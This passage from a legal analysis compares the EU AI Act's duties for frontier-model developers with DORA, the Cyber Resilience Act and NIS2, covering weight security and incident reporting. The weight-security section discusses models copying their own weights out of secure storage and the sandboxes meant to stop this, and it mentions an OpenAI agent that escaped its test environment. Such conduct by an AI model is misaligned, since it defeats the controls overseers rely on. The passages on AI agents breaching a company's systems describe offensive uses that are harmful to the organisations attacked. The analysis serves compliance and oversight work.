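This precedence does not extend to suppliers. Recital 20 describes DORA's oversight of cloud companies as complementary to supervision under NIS2, so a cloud company on the list of critical suppliers is subject to both. A developer that also runs a cloud service would need to include both laws in its mapping, while the bank can leave out most of NIS2.

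### A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers

DORA could also miss some failures within its own field. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that resilience rules mostly focus on outages, while AI systems often fail without one. Shelby calls this "silent degradation". In one example, a lender starts lending to a new group of customers, and its credit model becomes less and less accurate for them. The model still scores every application on time, so monitoring detects no problem. The same can happen when a supplier changes the underlying model without telling the companies that use it.

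The criticism best fits the UK's rules, under which a financial firm identifies its important services and sets an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it could accept. Firms usually express this limit as a length of time, so a service that never goes down stays within it.

DORA requires systems to be reliable and able to process data accurately, and its definition of a critical or important function mentions defective performance as well as interruption. But an event counts as an ICT-related incident only if it compromises the security of network and information systems. A credit model that becomes less accurate because the lender's customers have changed probably does not meet that test, whereas one that an attacker had altered to produce the same wrong scores would.

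Shelby proposes a five-step remedy. The firm first lists every AI component that an important service depends on, including those hidden in purchased software. It then ranks them by how critical they are and how easily it could replace or manage without them. Next, it sets limits for wrong answers as well as outages, and monitors the model against them. It arranges a fallback, such as a staffed call centre, and practises using it. Last, it adds up its dependence on each AI supplier across all its services, because several minor uses of one model can together create a major risk.

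The fallback step is the most demanding. Shelby writes that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". For example, a bank that dismissed its loan officers after introducing an AI tool could not rely on them if the tool failed.

The proposal relies heavily on UK rules. The first and third steps use UK concepts, and most of the regulatory evidence comes from the Bank of England and other British authorities. Shelby links each step to duties in DORA and the AI Act only in outline, and tests the method only on three invented examples. Shelby also expected the UK to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, the British counterpart of DORA's critical suppliers. By November 2026 the Treasury had named nine companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third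 parties*).

As Shelby acknowledges, it is also much harder for a bank to monitor a model it reaches over the internet than one it hosts, because the developer may change the online version without notice. The bank could ask for advance notice in its contract, and for critical functions DORA's notice terms may already require it. Even so, the five steps would mainly protect the bank and its customers. They would not show whether the model could help with a cyberattack on somebody else.

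### What EU financial supervisors said in 2026

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) recommended steps much like Shelby's: financial firms should map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, and monitor their models more closely (Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*).

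In most of their statements, however, supervisors treat frontier AI as a tool for attackers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, issued a formal but non-binding warning in June. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes models that can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks within minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. Banks could then face so many urgent fixes that they would have to choose between leaving systems exposed and installing updates without enough testing. The ECB had asked significant banks to prepare action plans by 31 October.

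The ESRB also warned about dependence on a few AI developers, which themselves depend on cloud companies. It noted that most of the leading developers are outside the EU, and called for measures to give the EU adequate access to new frontier models so that its institutions can use them for defence.

On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities, the three bodies that oversee critical suppliers, followed with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They called DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" for managing the risks, and encouraged financial firms to keep complete inventories of their systems, scan continuously for weaknesses and rehearse attacks that hit several systems at once. Goodwin points out that the statement created no new duties for developers. The authorities also asked critical suppliers how they manage these risks, and plan to include AI-enabled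 threats in their 2027 examinations.

These statements concern only cyber offence, one of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires developers to address. A bank with good defences reduces the damage from an attack, but this does not fulfil any of the developer's duties. DORA helps even less with the other three risks.

### Grading DORA against the eleven duties

The table assumes that the Californian developer sells the bank online access to a model that supports a critical or important function. DORA's indirect coverage is more limited for less important uses, and it largely disappears if the bank downloads the weights and receives no continuing service, or if the developer uses the model only internally. As in the CRA table, "gap" refers only to the law being mapped, here DORA.

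The last column shows what would change if the authorities designated the developer as a critical supplier. Even where that column shows partial coverage, the coverage is weak because the developer could reject the overseer's recommendations without being fined.

| No. | Duty under the AI Act | Nearest DORA requirement | Grade today | Grade if designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical documentation | The bank's records of its systems and contracts | Gap | Gap; the overseer can request records, but on the service and not on the model's training |
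| 2 | Customer information | Contract terms describing the service, its location and its performance | Indirect cover; little on capabilities and limits unless the bank asks | Indirect cover |
| 3 | Notification and model report | The bank tells its supervisor about planned contracts for critical or important functions | Gap | Gap |
| 4 | Safety framework | The bank's framework for managing technology risk | Gap | Gap; the overseer examines risks to financial firms only |
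| 5 | Risk assessment | The bank's assessment of its supplier | Gap | Gap |
| 6 | Model evaluation | Resilience tests, including threat-led penetration tests | Gap; some results may serve as evidence | Gap |
| 7 | Release decision | The bank's decision to buy the service | Gap | Gap |
| 8 | Safety mitigations | Protection of the bank's systems against attack | Gap | Gap |
| 9 | Model security | Security standards, audits and penetration tests under the contract | Indirect cover, for the service the bank buys | Partial cover, for services to financial firms |
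| 10 | Incident reporting | Help with incidents and notice of problems affecting the service | Indirect cover; the developer informs the bank, not the AI Office | Partial cover, for incidents affecting financial firms |
| 11 | Internal responsibility | The bank's board answers for the bank's technology risk | Gap | Gap; the overseer examines governance, but not for systemic risk |

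## Which laws require a developer to protect its own systems and model weights?

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a developer to protect the model itself. DORA's contract terms instead protect the service a bank buys, and the CRA protects the servers behind an installed application. NIS2 may add a duty similar to the AI Act's for developers that count as cloud providers. This is where cybersecurity law and the AI Act come closest to requiring the same work.

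Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without most of its safeguards. Several of the example safety mitigations in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) work only on servers that the developer controls. A thief who runs the copy elsewhere avoids the developer's filters on requests and answers, as well as any rule limiting access to vetted customers. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them after it is stolen, but the thief can train it further until it stops. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is probably harder to undo, since the copy never learned that material.

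The developer also cannot update or withdraw a stolen copy, and a recall order from the Commission would have no effect on it.

### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55(1)(d) does not define the "adequate" level of cybersecurity it requires. Commitment 6 of the Code requires enough security to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release acceptable under the developer's own criteria. The commitment applies throughout the model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

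Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. As open models improve, more older closed models will qualify. The commitment does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. Article 55 does not contain this exemption.

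The developer first writes a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its measures should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

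The Code does not name government hackers. They would fall under "other expected threat actors", so a developer must plan for them only if it expects them. The developer has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities when it sets its security goal, and it would be hard to argue that no government is interested in a frontier model. Still, the developer makes this judgement, and the AI Office can only challenge it afterwards.

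The most specific measures protect "unreleased" weights, which seems to mean weights that the public cannot download. A model that thousands of companies use online would still count as unreleased in this sense. The developer must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and receive an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that does not keep its contents;
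- where appropriate, run the model in hardware that isolates the weights while they are in use;
- restrict and inspect physical access to data centres;
- approve each person and program that needs access to the weights, and check these approvals at least every six months;
- make it harder to extract the weights through the software that can reach them, for example by limiting how fast data can leave.

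Limiting how fast an interface can release data helps protect a frontier model's weights because the weights are very large. Copying them takes longer under such a limit, which gives the security team more time to notice.

The Code has separate requirements for insider threats. The developer must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of its personnel. The glossary's examples of insiders range from senior managers to industrial spies who get hired, and the definition also covers accidental leaks.

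It also includes AI models. A model "self-exfiltrates" if it copies its own weights out of secure storage. To make this less likely, the developer must run models in sandboxes (isolated environments). The developer must also check training data for signs of tampering. There is no report that the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 copied its own weights.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its model report to the AI Office. The model report also explains how the company's security compares with relevant standards or guidance. The Code's example is a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights.

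### When NIS2 binds a developer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, normally applies to a company only if it carries out an activity listed in one of two annexes, is at least medium-sized, and provides services or operates in the EU. Medium-sized starts at roughly 50 employees, so frontier developers are large enough. Member states can bring in some smaller companies, such as those whose failure would endanger public safety, but only if their activity is listed.

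Whether a developer carries out a listed activity is harder to settle. The best candidate is "cloud computing service", a digital service that gives customers on-demand, remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. The directive's recitals include software and applications among these resources and list software as a service as a type of cloud computing. A hosted model seems to fit, because the Frankfurt bank can open an account and start sending requests without speaking to anyone, and the developer's servers handle its requests alongside those of other customers.

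On balance, the text supports treating hosted models as cloud services, although neither the definition nor the recitals mention them. A reasonable objection is that the bank is buying answers from a model, not computing capacity that it administers, and that a broad reading would make almost every business website with user accounts a cloud service. A developer that also rents out servers or storage is a cloud provider on any reading.

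Other listed activities fit less well. Running a data centre counts only if the company offers it as a service, because the recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A "research organisation" is one whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. This could describe a young laboratory with few products, but probably not a company that earns most of its income from subscriptions.

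The classification also affects whether NIS2 covers companies based outside the EU. A cloud provider that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries it serves. If it does not, any of those countries may take legal action against it. No such rule applies to research organisations, which fall under the jurisdiction of the country where they are established. A Californian laboratory without a European office is therefore unlikely to come under NIS2 as a research organisation.

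If a foreign cloud provider does have offices in the EU, only the member state where it mostly takes its decisions on cybersecurity risk has jurisdiction. If it takes them outside the EU, jurisdiction goes to the state where it carries out its security operations or, if those are also outside the EU, to the state where its largest EU office is, by number of employees. So if the Californian developer runs its security from San Francisco and has 300 employees in Dublin and 40 in Paris, Irish law would apply to it. The choice of country matters because some national versions of NIS2 may be stricter than others.

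A mapping should also record which company in a corporate group NIS2 binds, because the duties fall on an "entity", which means a single natural or legal person. If the developer itself sells the cloud service, Article 21 covers both the systems it uses to provide the service and those it uses for its operations, which arguably include the training cluster. If an Irish subsidiary sells access while the American parent trains the model and keeps the master copy of the weights, NIS2 may bind only the subsidiary.

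Where NIS2 binds the developer itself, it could cover more than the AI Act does for models that the company uses only internally. Article 21 of NIS2 applies whether or not a model is on the market, so it could require the company to secure the systems that store an unreleased one.

### Article 21 beside the Code

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to network and information systems. The definition of these systems includes the data stored on them, and any event that compromises the confidentiality of that data is an incident. Stealing weights from a developer's servers therefore counts as an incident. A model copying itself off the servers would arguably count too, since Article 21 takes an "all-hazards approach" and applies regardless of who caused the event.

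The two laws set the required level of protection differently. Under NIS2, a company may consider the cost of security measures, and it weighs the measures against its size, its exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. Severity includes "societal and economic impact", so a national authority could argue that a model able to help build weapons needs stronger protection than a customer database. But the directive defines risk as potential loss or disruption caused by an incident, and its stated aim is to limit the impact on the company's customers and on other services. It is uncertain whether an authority would count an attack that someone planned months later with a stolen model, a danger the Code requires the developer to consider.

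The table compares the ten measures that Article 21 lists as a minimum with the Code's security measures.

| Measure in Article 21 of NIS2 | Nearest measure in the Code | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on risk analysis and system security | Security Goal | Similar, but only the Code ties the goal to what the model can do |
| Incident handling | A security team that monitors alerts, responds and restores systems | Largely the same |
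| Backups, disaster recovery and crisis management | Recovery from security breaches | NIS2 is wider |
| Supply-chain security | Background checks on contractors with access to weights | NIS2 is much wider |
| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance, including the handling of vulnerabilities | Software updates, reviews of interfaces, bug bounties and a channel for outside reports | Largely the same; only the Code singles out software that can reach the weights |
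| Checks on whether security measures work | Independent reviews, simulated attacks and staff integrity tests | Largely the same; the Code is more specific |
| Basic security practices and training | Email filtering, rules on removable media and training on insider threats | Largely the same |
| Policies on cryptography and encryption | At least 256-bit encryption, protected keys and isolation of weights in use | The Code is stricter |
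| Staff security, access control and asset management | Background checks, access limits and a register of all copies of the weights | Similar; the Code is more specific about weights |
| Multi-factor authentication and secure communications, including in emergencies | Multi-factor authentication | NIS2 is wider on communications |

These are only the headings of NIS2. Under Article 21, the Commission also had to adopt detailed technical requirements for cloud providers and some other digital companies by October 2024, so a developer in that group should compare the Code with those requirements too.

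Backups show why a developer has to consider NIS2 and the Code together. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another building serves NIS2 by helping the service recover from a fire, but under the Code the developer also has to register, encrypt and guard that copy. The developer can satisfy both only if the people planning for disasters work with those protecting the weights.

Graux and colleagues found that NIS2 and the AI Act overlap strongly on supply chains for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems. The overlap is small for model security because the Code's list hardly mentions suppliers. A developer that rents its training cluster must still protect the weights there, but the Code does not specify how to vet the company that owns the machines.

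Three of the Code's measures have no clear equivalent among the ten: sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, limits on how fast data can leave an interface, and checks of training data for tampering. NIS2 partly covers the last one, since an intruder who alters stored data compromises its integrity. It probably does not cover data poisoned on a public website before the developer collected it.

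### Grading NIS2 against the eleven duties

The grades assume that the developer is a cloud provider under NIS2. If it carries out no activity listed in NIS2, every row is a gap in that law, except for indirect cover through customers. For example, a power plant operator has to check its direct suppliers, so it would probably ask a developer that sells it a model about duties 2 and 9. A developer that sells only through another company is not a direct supplier, so the operator might never ask it anything.

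| No. | Duty under the AI Act | Nearest NIS2 requirement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical documentation | Written security policies | Gap |
| 2 | Customer information | Telling customers how to respond to significant cyber threats | Gap; nothing on the model's capabilities or limits |
| 3 | Notification and model report | Registration with the national authority | Gap |
| 4 | Safety framework | Policies on risk analysis | Gap |
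| 5 | Risk assessment | Analysis of risks to the company's systems | Gap |
| 6 | Model evaluation | Checks on whether security measures work | Gap |
| 7 | Release decision | None | Gap |
| 8 | Safety mitigations | Protection of systems against incidents | Gap |
| 9 | Model security | The ten measures in Article 21 | Partial cover; much of the same work, but no explicit duty to match security to the model's capabilities |
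| 10 | Incident reporting | Reports of significant incidents to national cybersecurity authorities | Partial cover, for security incidents only |
| 11 | Internal responsibility | Management approves and oversees security measures | Gap; does not extend to systemic risk |

### Certificates and the January 2026 proposals

A developer could also seek a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. Certification is voluntary by default, but NIS2 allows member states to require companies to use certified products, services or processes, and the Commission can require this of whole categories of company. Under the AI Act, a suitable certificate creates a presumption that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements. Article 55 contains no similar presumption, so a certificate for a developer's hosting service would only be evidence for the AI Office to weigh.

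On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, covers ENISA, certification and the security of technology supply chains. A second proposal would amend NIS2 so that, according to the European Parliament's summary, companies bound by it could obtain a certificate for their whole organisation's security and use it to help show compliance. The European Commission (2026) says the amendments would also simplify the rules on jurisdiction and give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of companies that work across borders.

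For a developer that is already a cloud provider, these changes could replace several audits with one certificate and make it clearer which country supervises the company. But the Commission does not list adding AI developers to NIS2 among its aims, and the proposed certificates are meant to help with NIS2, not with Article 55. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that the Commission also wants to clarify the directive's scope. For developers, the most useful clarification would be whether a hosted model is a cloud service.

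Neither proposal appears to be law yet. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that both went to the Parliament's industry committee, and that the Parliament's research service found the Commission had made a strong case for reforming the Cybersecurity Act but had left gaps in its analysis. BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), a legislative tracker entry, dates the last activity on the NIS2 amendments to 9 June 2026 and lists the Parliament as still preparing its first-reading position. The National Law Review reports that once the two laws pass, the new Cybersecurity Act would apply immediately, but member states would have a year to transpose the NIS2 changes.

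### Protections in both laws, and developers outside the Code

The Code and NIS2 overlap on ordinary security for a signatory that is also a cloud provider. Both call for access control, encryption, software updates, staff training, testing and a team that responds to intrusions. The developer can do this work once and show the same records to the AI Office and the national authority, although neither has to accept the other's conclusions. The requirements for backups, supplier vetting and emergency communications come mainly from NIS2.

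The protections most specific to frontier models rest on the AI Act alone. They include measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems and, most importantly, the principle that security must increase with the harm a stolen copy could do. If the developer is not a cloud provider, nearly all of its duty to protect the weights comes from the AI Act. The exceptions are the CRA's requirements for installed applications and any protections customers demand by contract.

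Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, do not have to use its definition of an attacker, its encryption standard or its six-monthly access checks. But Soder and Prović expect the Code to show how the Commission will interpret the Act, so the AI Office is likely to consider it when judging these developers' own measures under Article 55(1)(d). These developers also cannot count on the exemption for models weaker than an open one, because it exists only in the Code.

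A developer's duties under NIS2 do not depend on whether it has signed the Code of Practice. For a non-signatory that runs a cloud service, Article 21 and its technical requirements may be the most detailed binding security rules. An audit against them would help its case with the AI Office, but it would still have to show separately that its models cannot easily copy themselves out of its systems and that its defences are strong enough for what those models can do.

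## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

The AI Act, the CRA, DORA and NIS2 all require companies to report incidents. Three of the four laws use deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and a month in some form, but the events that trigger reporting differ much more between the laws than the deadlines do.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach, to which the model contributed | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
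| CRA, vulnerabilities | Manufacturer | An attacker actively exploits a vulnerability in the product | Early warning within 24 hours; full notification within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| CRA, incidents | Manufacturer | A severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report within a month of the 72-hour notification | National CSIRT and ENISA |
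| DORA | Financial firm | A major incident in the systems behind its critical or important functions | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest intermediate report | Financial supervisor |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a listed sector | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report within a month of the 72-hour notification | National CSIRT or other competent authority |

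Each member state must set up a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). If an incident exposes personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually also requires the company responsible for the data to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours.

The CRA deadlines come from the European Commission's page on reporting. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* adds that the one-month deadline for severe incidents runs from the 72-hour notification. The CRA's reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before its other requirements begin in December 2027. DORA's hour limits are in a supplementary law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301. The NIS2 deadlines are in Article 23 of the directive.

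Article 55 itself sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The numbers of days come from Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets the deadline for the first report by the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage, whether by a person or by the model itself;
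- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the harms that make an incident "serious" under the Act. Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list and come from the Code instead. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it need not report a theft of weights until the theft leads to one of the harms on Steptoe's list, though the AI Office might well disagree.

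The reporting periods also start at different times. A manufacturer's period starts when it learns that someone is exploiting its product, while a signatory's starts when it learns that its model was involved in the incident, which could be months after the harm. A developer with fifteen days to report may therefore meet its deadline but still report after everyone else.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

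In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

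The GDPR is the law most likely to apply, because the agents reached salary records and customer details. Anthropic would have to notify a data-protection authority if the GDPR covers its handling of that data and the exposure puts people at risk.

On these facts, Anthropic probably had nothing to report under Article 55. Nobody took the weights, and the Code's deadlines apply only where the developer's model contributed to the incident. But if Cathedral's agents ran on Claude, Anthropic's own model would have contributed to the cyberattack on Anthropic, and the company would have to decide whether the breach was "serious".

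Any reporting duty under the CRA would fall on the companies that made the business software. If a program was a product covered by the Act, its manufacturer would have to report a vulnerability that a malicious actor had exploited. A recital exempts flaws that people find through good-faith security testing, so the manufacturer's duty may depend on whose account of Cathedral's conduct is right. Anthropic said Cathedral broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it followed research standards.

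NIS2 is relevant only if the Anthropic company that runs these systems counts as a cloud provider. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 would then determine whether the incident is significant. The exposure of customer account details could qualify as a suspected malicious act that compromises data related to the cloud service. The exposure of internal messages could also qualify, if it could lead to the theft of trade secrets. A bank that is an Anthropic customer would have to report under DORA only if the exposure became a major incident for the bank, which seems unlikely for contact details.

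### A bank loses the model behind its loan tool

Suppose the Californian developer discovers that one of its models gives dangerous advice on pathogens and withdraws it the same day. Although there has been no attack, the Frankfurt bank's loan tool, which supports a critical function, stops working for two days while the bank switches to another model.

The bank almost certainly has to report this under DORA. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, an incident without malicious access is major if it affects critical services and exceeds at least two thresholds. One threshold is more than two hours' downtime of a service that supports a critical function, and another is an effect on more than 10 percent of the service's clients. The bank can later reclassify the incident as non-major using an option on the reporting form in the European Union's *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting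 of major incidents* (2025).

The case would be less clear if the developer had announced the withdrawal six months earlier and the bank had missed the date, because DORA counts only events "unplanned by the financial entity". A supervisor would probably still treat the outage as unplanned, since the bank did not intend its tool to stop.

Article 55 does not require the developer to report the outage. Delayed loans are not among the listed kinds of serious harm, and a two-day disruption is not irreversible. If the dangerous advice had already contributed to a serious injury, the developer would have to report the injury, which is a separate event from the outage.

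NIS2 is harder to apply, even if the developer is a cloud provider. Under the implementing regulation, an incident is significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, but scheduled interruptions do not count. A deliberate withdrawal without notice, with the developer's other models still running, is not clearly either a complete outage or a scheduled interruption. The CRA does not apply because the bank uses the model over the internet and nobody has exploited a product.

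The developer may have withdrawn the model because it found the risk unacceptable and the Code then required withdrawal. A safety measure under one law would then have caused an incident that another company must report under a different law.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the loan tool, the bank will also have to report serious incidents involving the tool under Article 73. If a provider of such a tool already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. If DORA's duty counts as equivalent, the bank would still have to report illegal discrimination against applicants by the tool, for example, but not other serious incidents, under Article 73. Article 55 has no similar provision for developers.

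### An attacker gets help from a model

The second constructed case is an attack on a hospital. A customer with an ordinary paid account uses the developer's model to find a flaw in the hospital's records software and write a program that exploits it. The attack locks staff out of the records for a week. The hospital postpones operations, but nobody dies and it recovers all the data. The developer's own systems remain secure.

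A developer that has signed the Code would have five days to report the attack after learning of its model's role. The model need not be the only cause, because the Code covers indirect involvement, and the developer must report once it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". How much the model must have helped is open to interpretation. A model that wrote the whole program clearly contributed, but one that only summarised the software's public manual probably did not, because the attacker could have managed without it.

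The developer may never hear of the attack unless it looks. The Code requires it to check sources such as police reports, news articles, social media and incident databases. It must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents to the developer or the AI Office. The first report must describe what the developer knows about the harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. A root cause analysis, including the inputs and any failed safeguards, can follow.

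Other organisations may have to report the same attack. The hospital would report under NIS2, because health is a listed sector, and under the GDPR if the attack compromised patients' data. The manufacturer of the records software would report the exploited vulnerability under the CRA, unless the software is exempt as a medical device. DORA does not apply. The hospital and the manufacturer can file complete reports without mentioning the AI model, which they may not know about.

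These reports could also contradict each other. In *Four clocks, one incident*, Chatzitheodorou argues that when several duties apply, a bigger practical risk than timing is that the first filing may become the official record, and authorities may judge everything the company says later against it. A company might therefore hesitate to describe its model's role on day five. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice.

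Now suppose the police arrest the customer before the attack. The model has given the same help, but nobody has exploited the flaw, the hospital is working normally and no one has come to harm. None of the four laws then requires a report. Under the Code this is a "near miss", and the developer has to include data on near misses only when it reports a serious incident that seems connected to them. The same is true if a user gets substantial help with a biological weapon but never tries to build it. The developer might still have to revise its risk assessment.

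### The proposed single entry point

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would create a single EU portal for incident reports. A company would file one report, and the portal would forward it to each authority that needs it. ENISA would run the portal, which would be broader than the reporting platform it already runs for the CRA.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the proposal would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the CRA, the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which protects essential services such as energy and water. The list does not include the AI Act. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add the AI Act to the proposal and to introduce a single reporting template and consistent deadlines.

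The portal would mostly change where companies send their reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers, required content and deadlines would stay the same. The hospital could use one form for its NIS2 and GDPR reports, but the developer would still report separately to the AI Office.

Member states have resisted a central portal. In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed an EU information point instead, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). According to Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, by June more than a dozen governments supported a compromise in which ENISA would run the information point and each country could have its own entry point, as long as the national systems could exchange data.

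The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted a similar position on 21 October. The Council wants one entry point per member state alongside the EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, and negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after the Parliament agrees its own position. Two of the Parliament's committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Commission's version would apply only 18 to 24 months after entering into force, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

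The name "Digital Omnibus" also covers the AI Act amendments that have been in force since July 2026, but those amendments did not create the entry point. The Commission proposed them on the same day but as a separate law. The Parliament approved them in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

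### One row for each event

The earlier tables show incident reporting as partly covered by the CRA and NIS2. That is correct for a developer bound by those laws, but a single row doesn't show which incidents are covered. A compliance team could conclude that it only needs to add the AI Office as a recipient in its existing reporting process. In the hospital case, that process would never start, because only an intrusion into the developer's own systems or products triggers it.

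A more reliable mapping has a row for each type of event and names the company that must report it. The table below assumes that the developer has signed the Code and is a cloud provider under NIS2.

| Event | AI Act with the Code | CRA | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies weights from the training cluster | Developer | Probably nobody | Nobody | Developer, if the same company runs the cluster |
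| An attacker exploits a flaw in the developer's desktop assistant | Developer, if the model contributed to a serious breach or harm | Developer | A bank that uses the assistant, if the incident is major for it | Developer, if the attack significantly affects its cloud service |
| A technical fault stops the hosted model for a day | Normally nobody | Nobody | A bank that depends on it, if the incident is major for it | Developer |
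| An attacker uses the model against someone else | Developer, if the breach or harm is serious | Manufacturer of any product whose flaw the attacker exploits | The victim, if it is a financial firm and the incident is major | The victim, if NIS2 covers it and the incident is significant |
| The model gives dangerous help, but no attack or harm follows | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Incidents during a developer's internal use of a model would need another row, which depends on how far the AI Act applies before release.

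## Which safety duties have no counterpart, and which risks does no EU law cover?

Seven of the eleven duties have no counterpart in the CRA, DORA or NIS2: the model report, the safety framework, risk assessment, model evaluation, the release decision, safety mitigations and internal responsibility. These matters are still regulated, because all seven duties come from the AI Act or its Code of Practice. People use the word "gap" for at least three different findings, which call for different responses.

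| Finding | When it applies | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from cybersecurity law | The AI Act contains the duty, but DORA, the CRA and NIS2 do not | Testing whether a general-purpose model helps people make biological weapons | Nothing has to change; the developer follows the AI Act |
| Missing from all EU law | No EU law requires the company to deal with the risk before harm occurs | The same test for a model that only designs proteins | A new law, or a wider reading of an existing one |
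| Incomplete duty | A law contains the duty, but it has no start date yet, no agreed method or no supervisor able to check it | Tracking how a high-risk AI agent's behaviour changes over time | Standards, guidance, staff and information |

### Duties found only in the AI Act

DORA, the CRA and NIS2 protect systems against attacks and failures, but the seven duties mostly concern harm a model can do while working as built. Nannini and colleagues similarly distinguish cybersecurity, which protects systems from unauthorised access, manipulation and disruption, from product safety, which protects people from a product's hazards whether or not anyone has attacked it. The CRA can therefore require an AI agent to be secure, but not to do no harm in normal operation.

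A manufacturer can usually fix a vulnerability without making the product less useful. A dangerous capability is harder to remove, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone planning an attack. Some risk will often remain, so the developer has to decide whether it is acceptable. The CRA stops some products from being sold, but a model could pass the CRA's security test and still be too dangerous to release.

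Outside evaluation differs in much the same way. The testers a bank hires under DORA are skilled at breaking into systems but may be unable to help with a test about virology. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so even within the AI Act the duty to use them comes from the Code.

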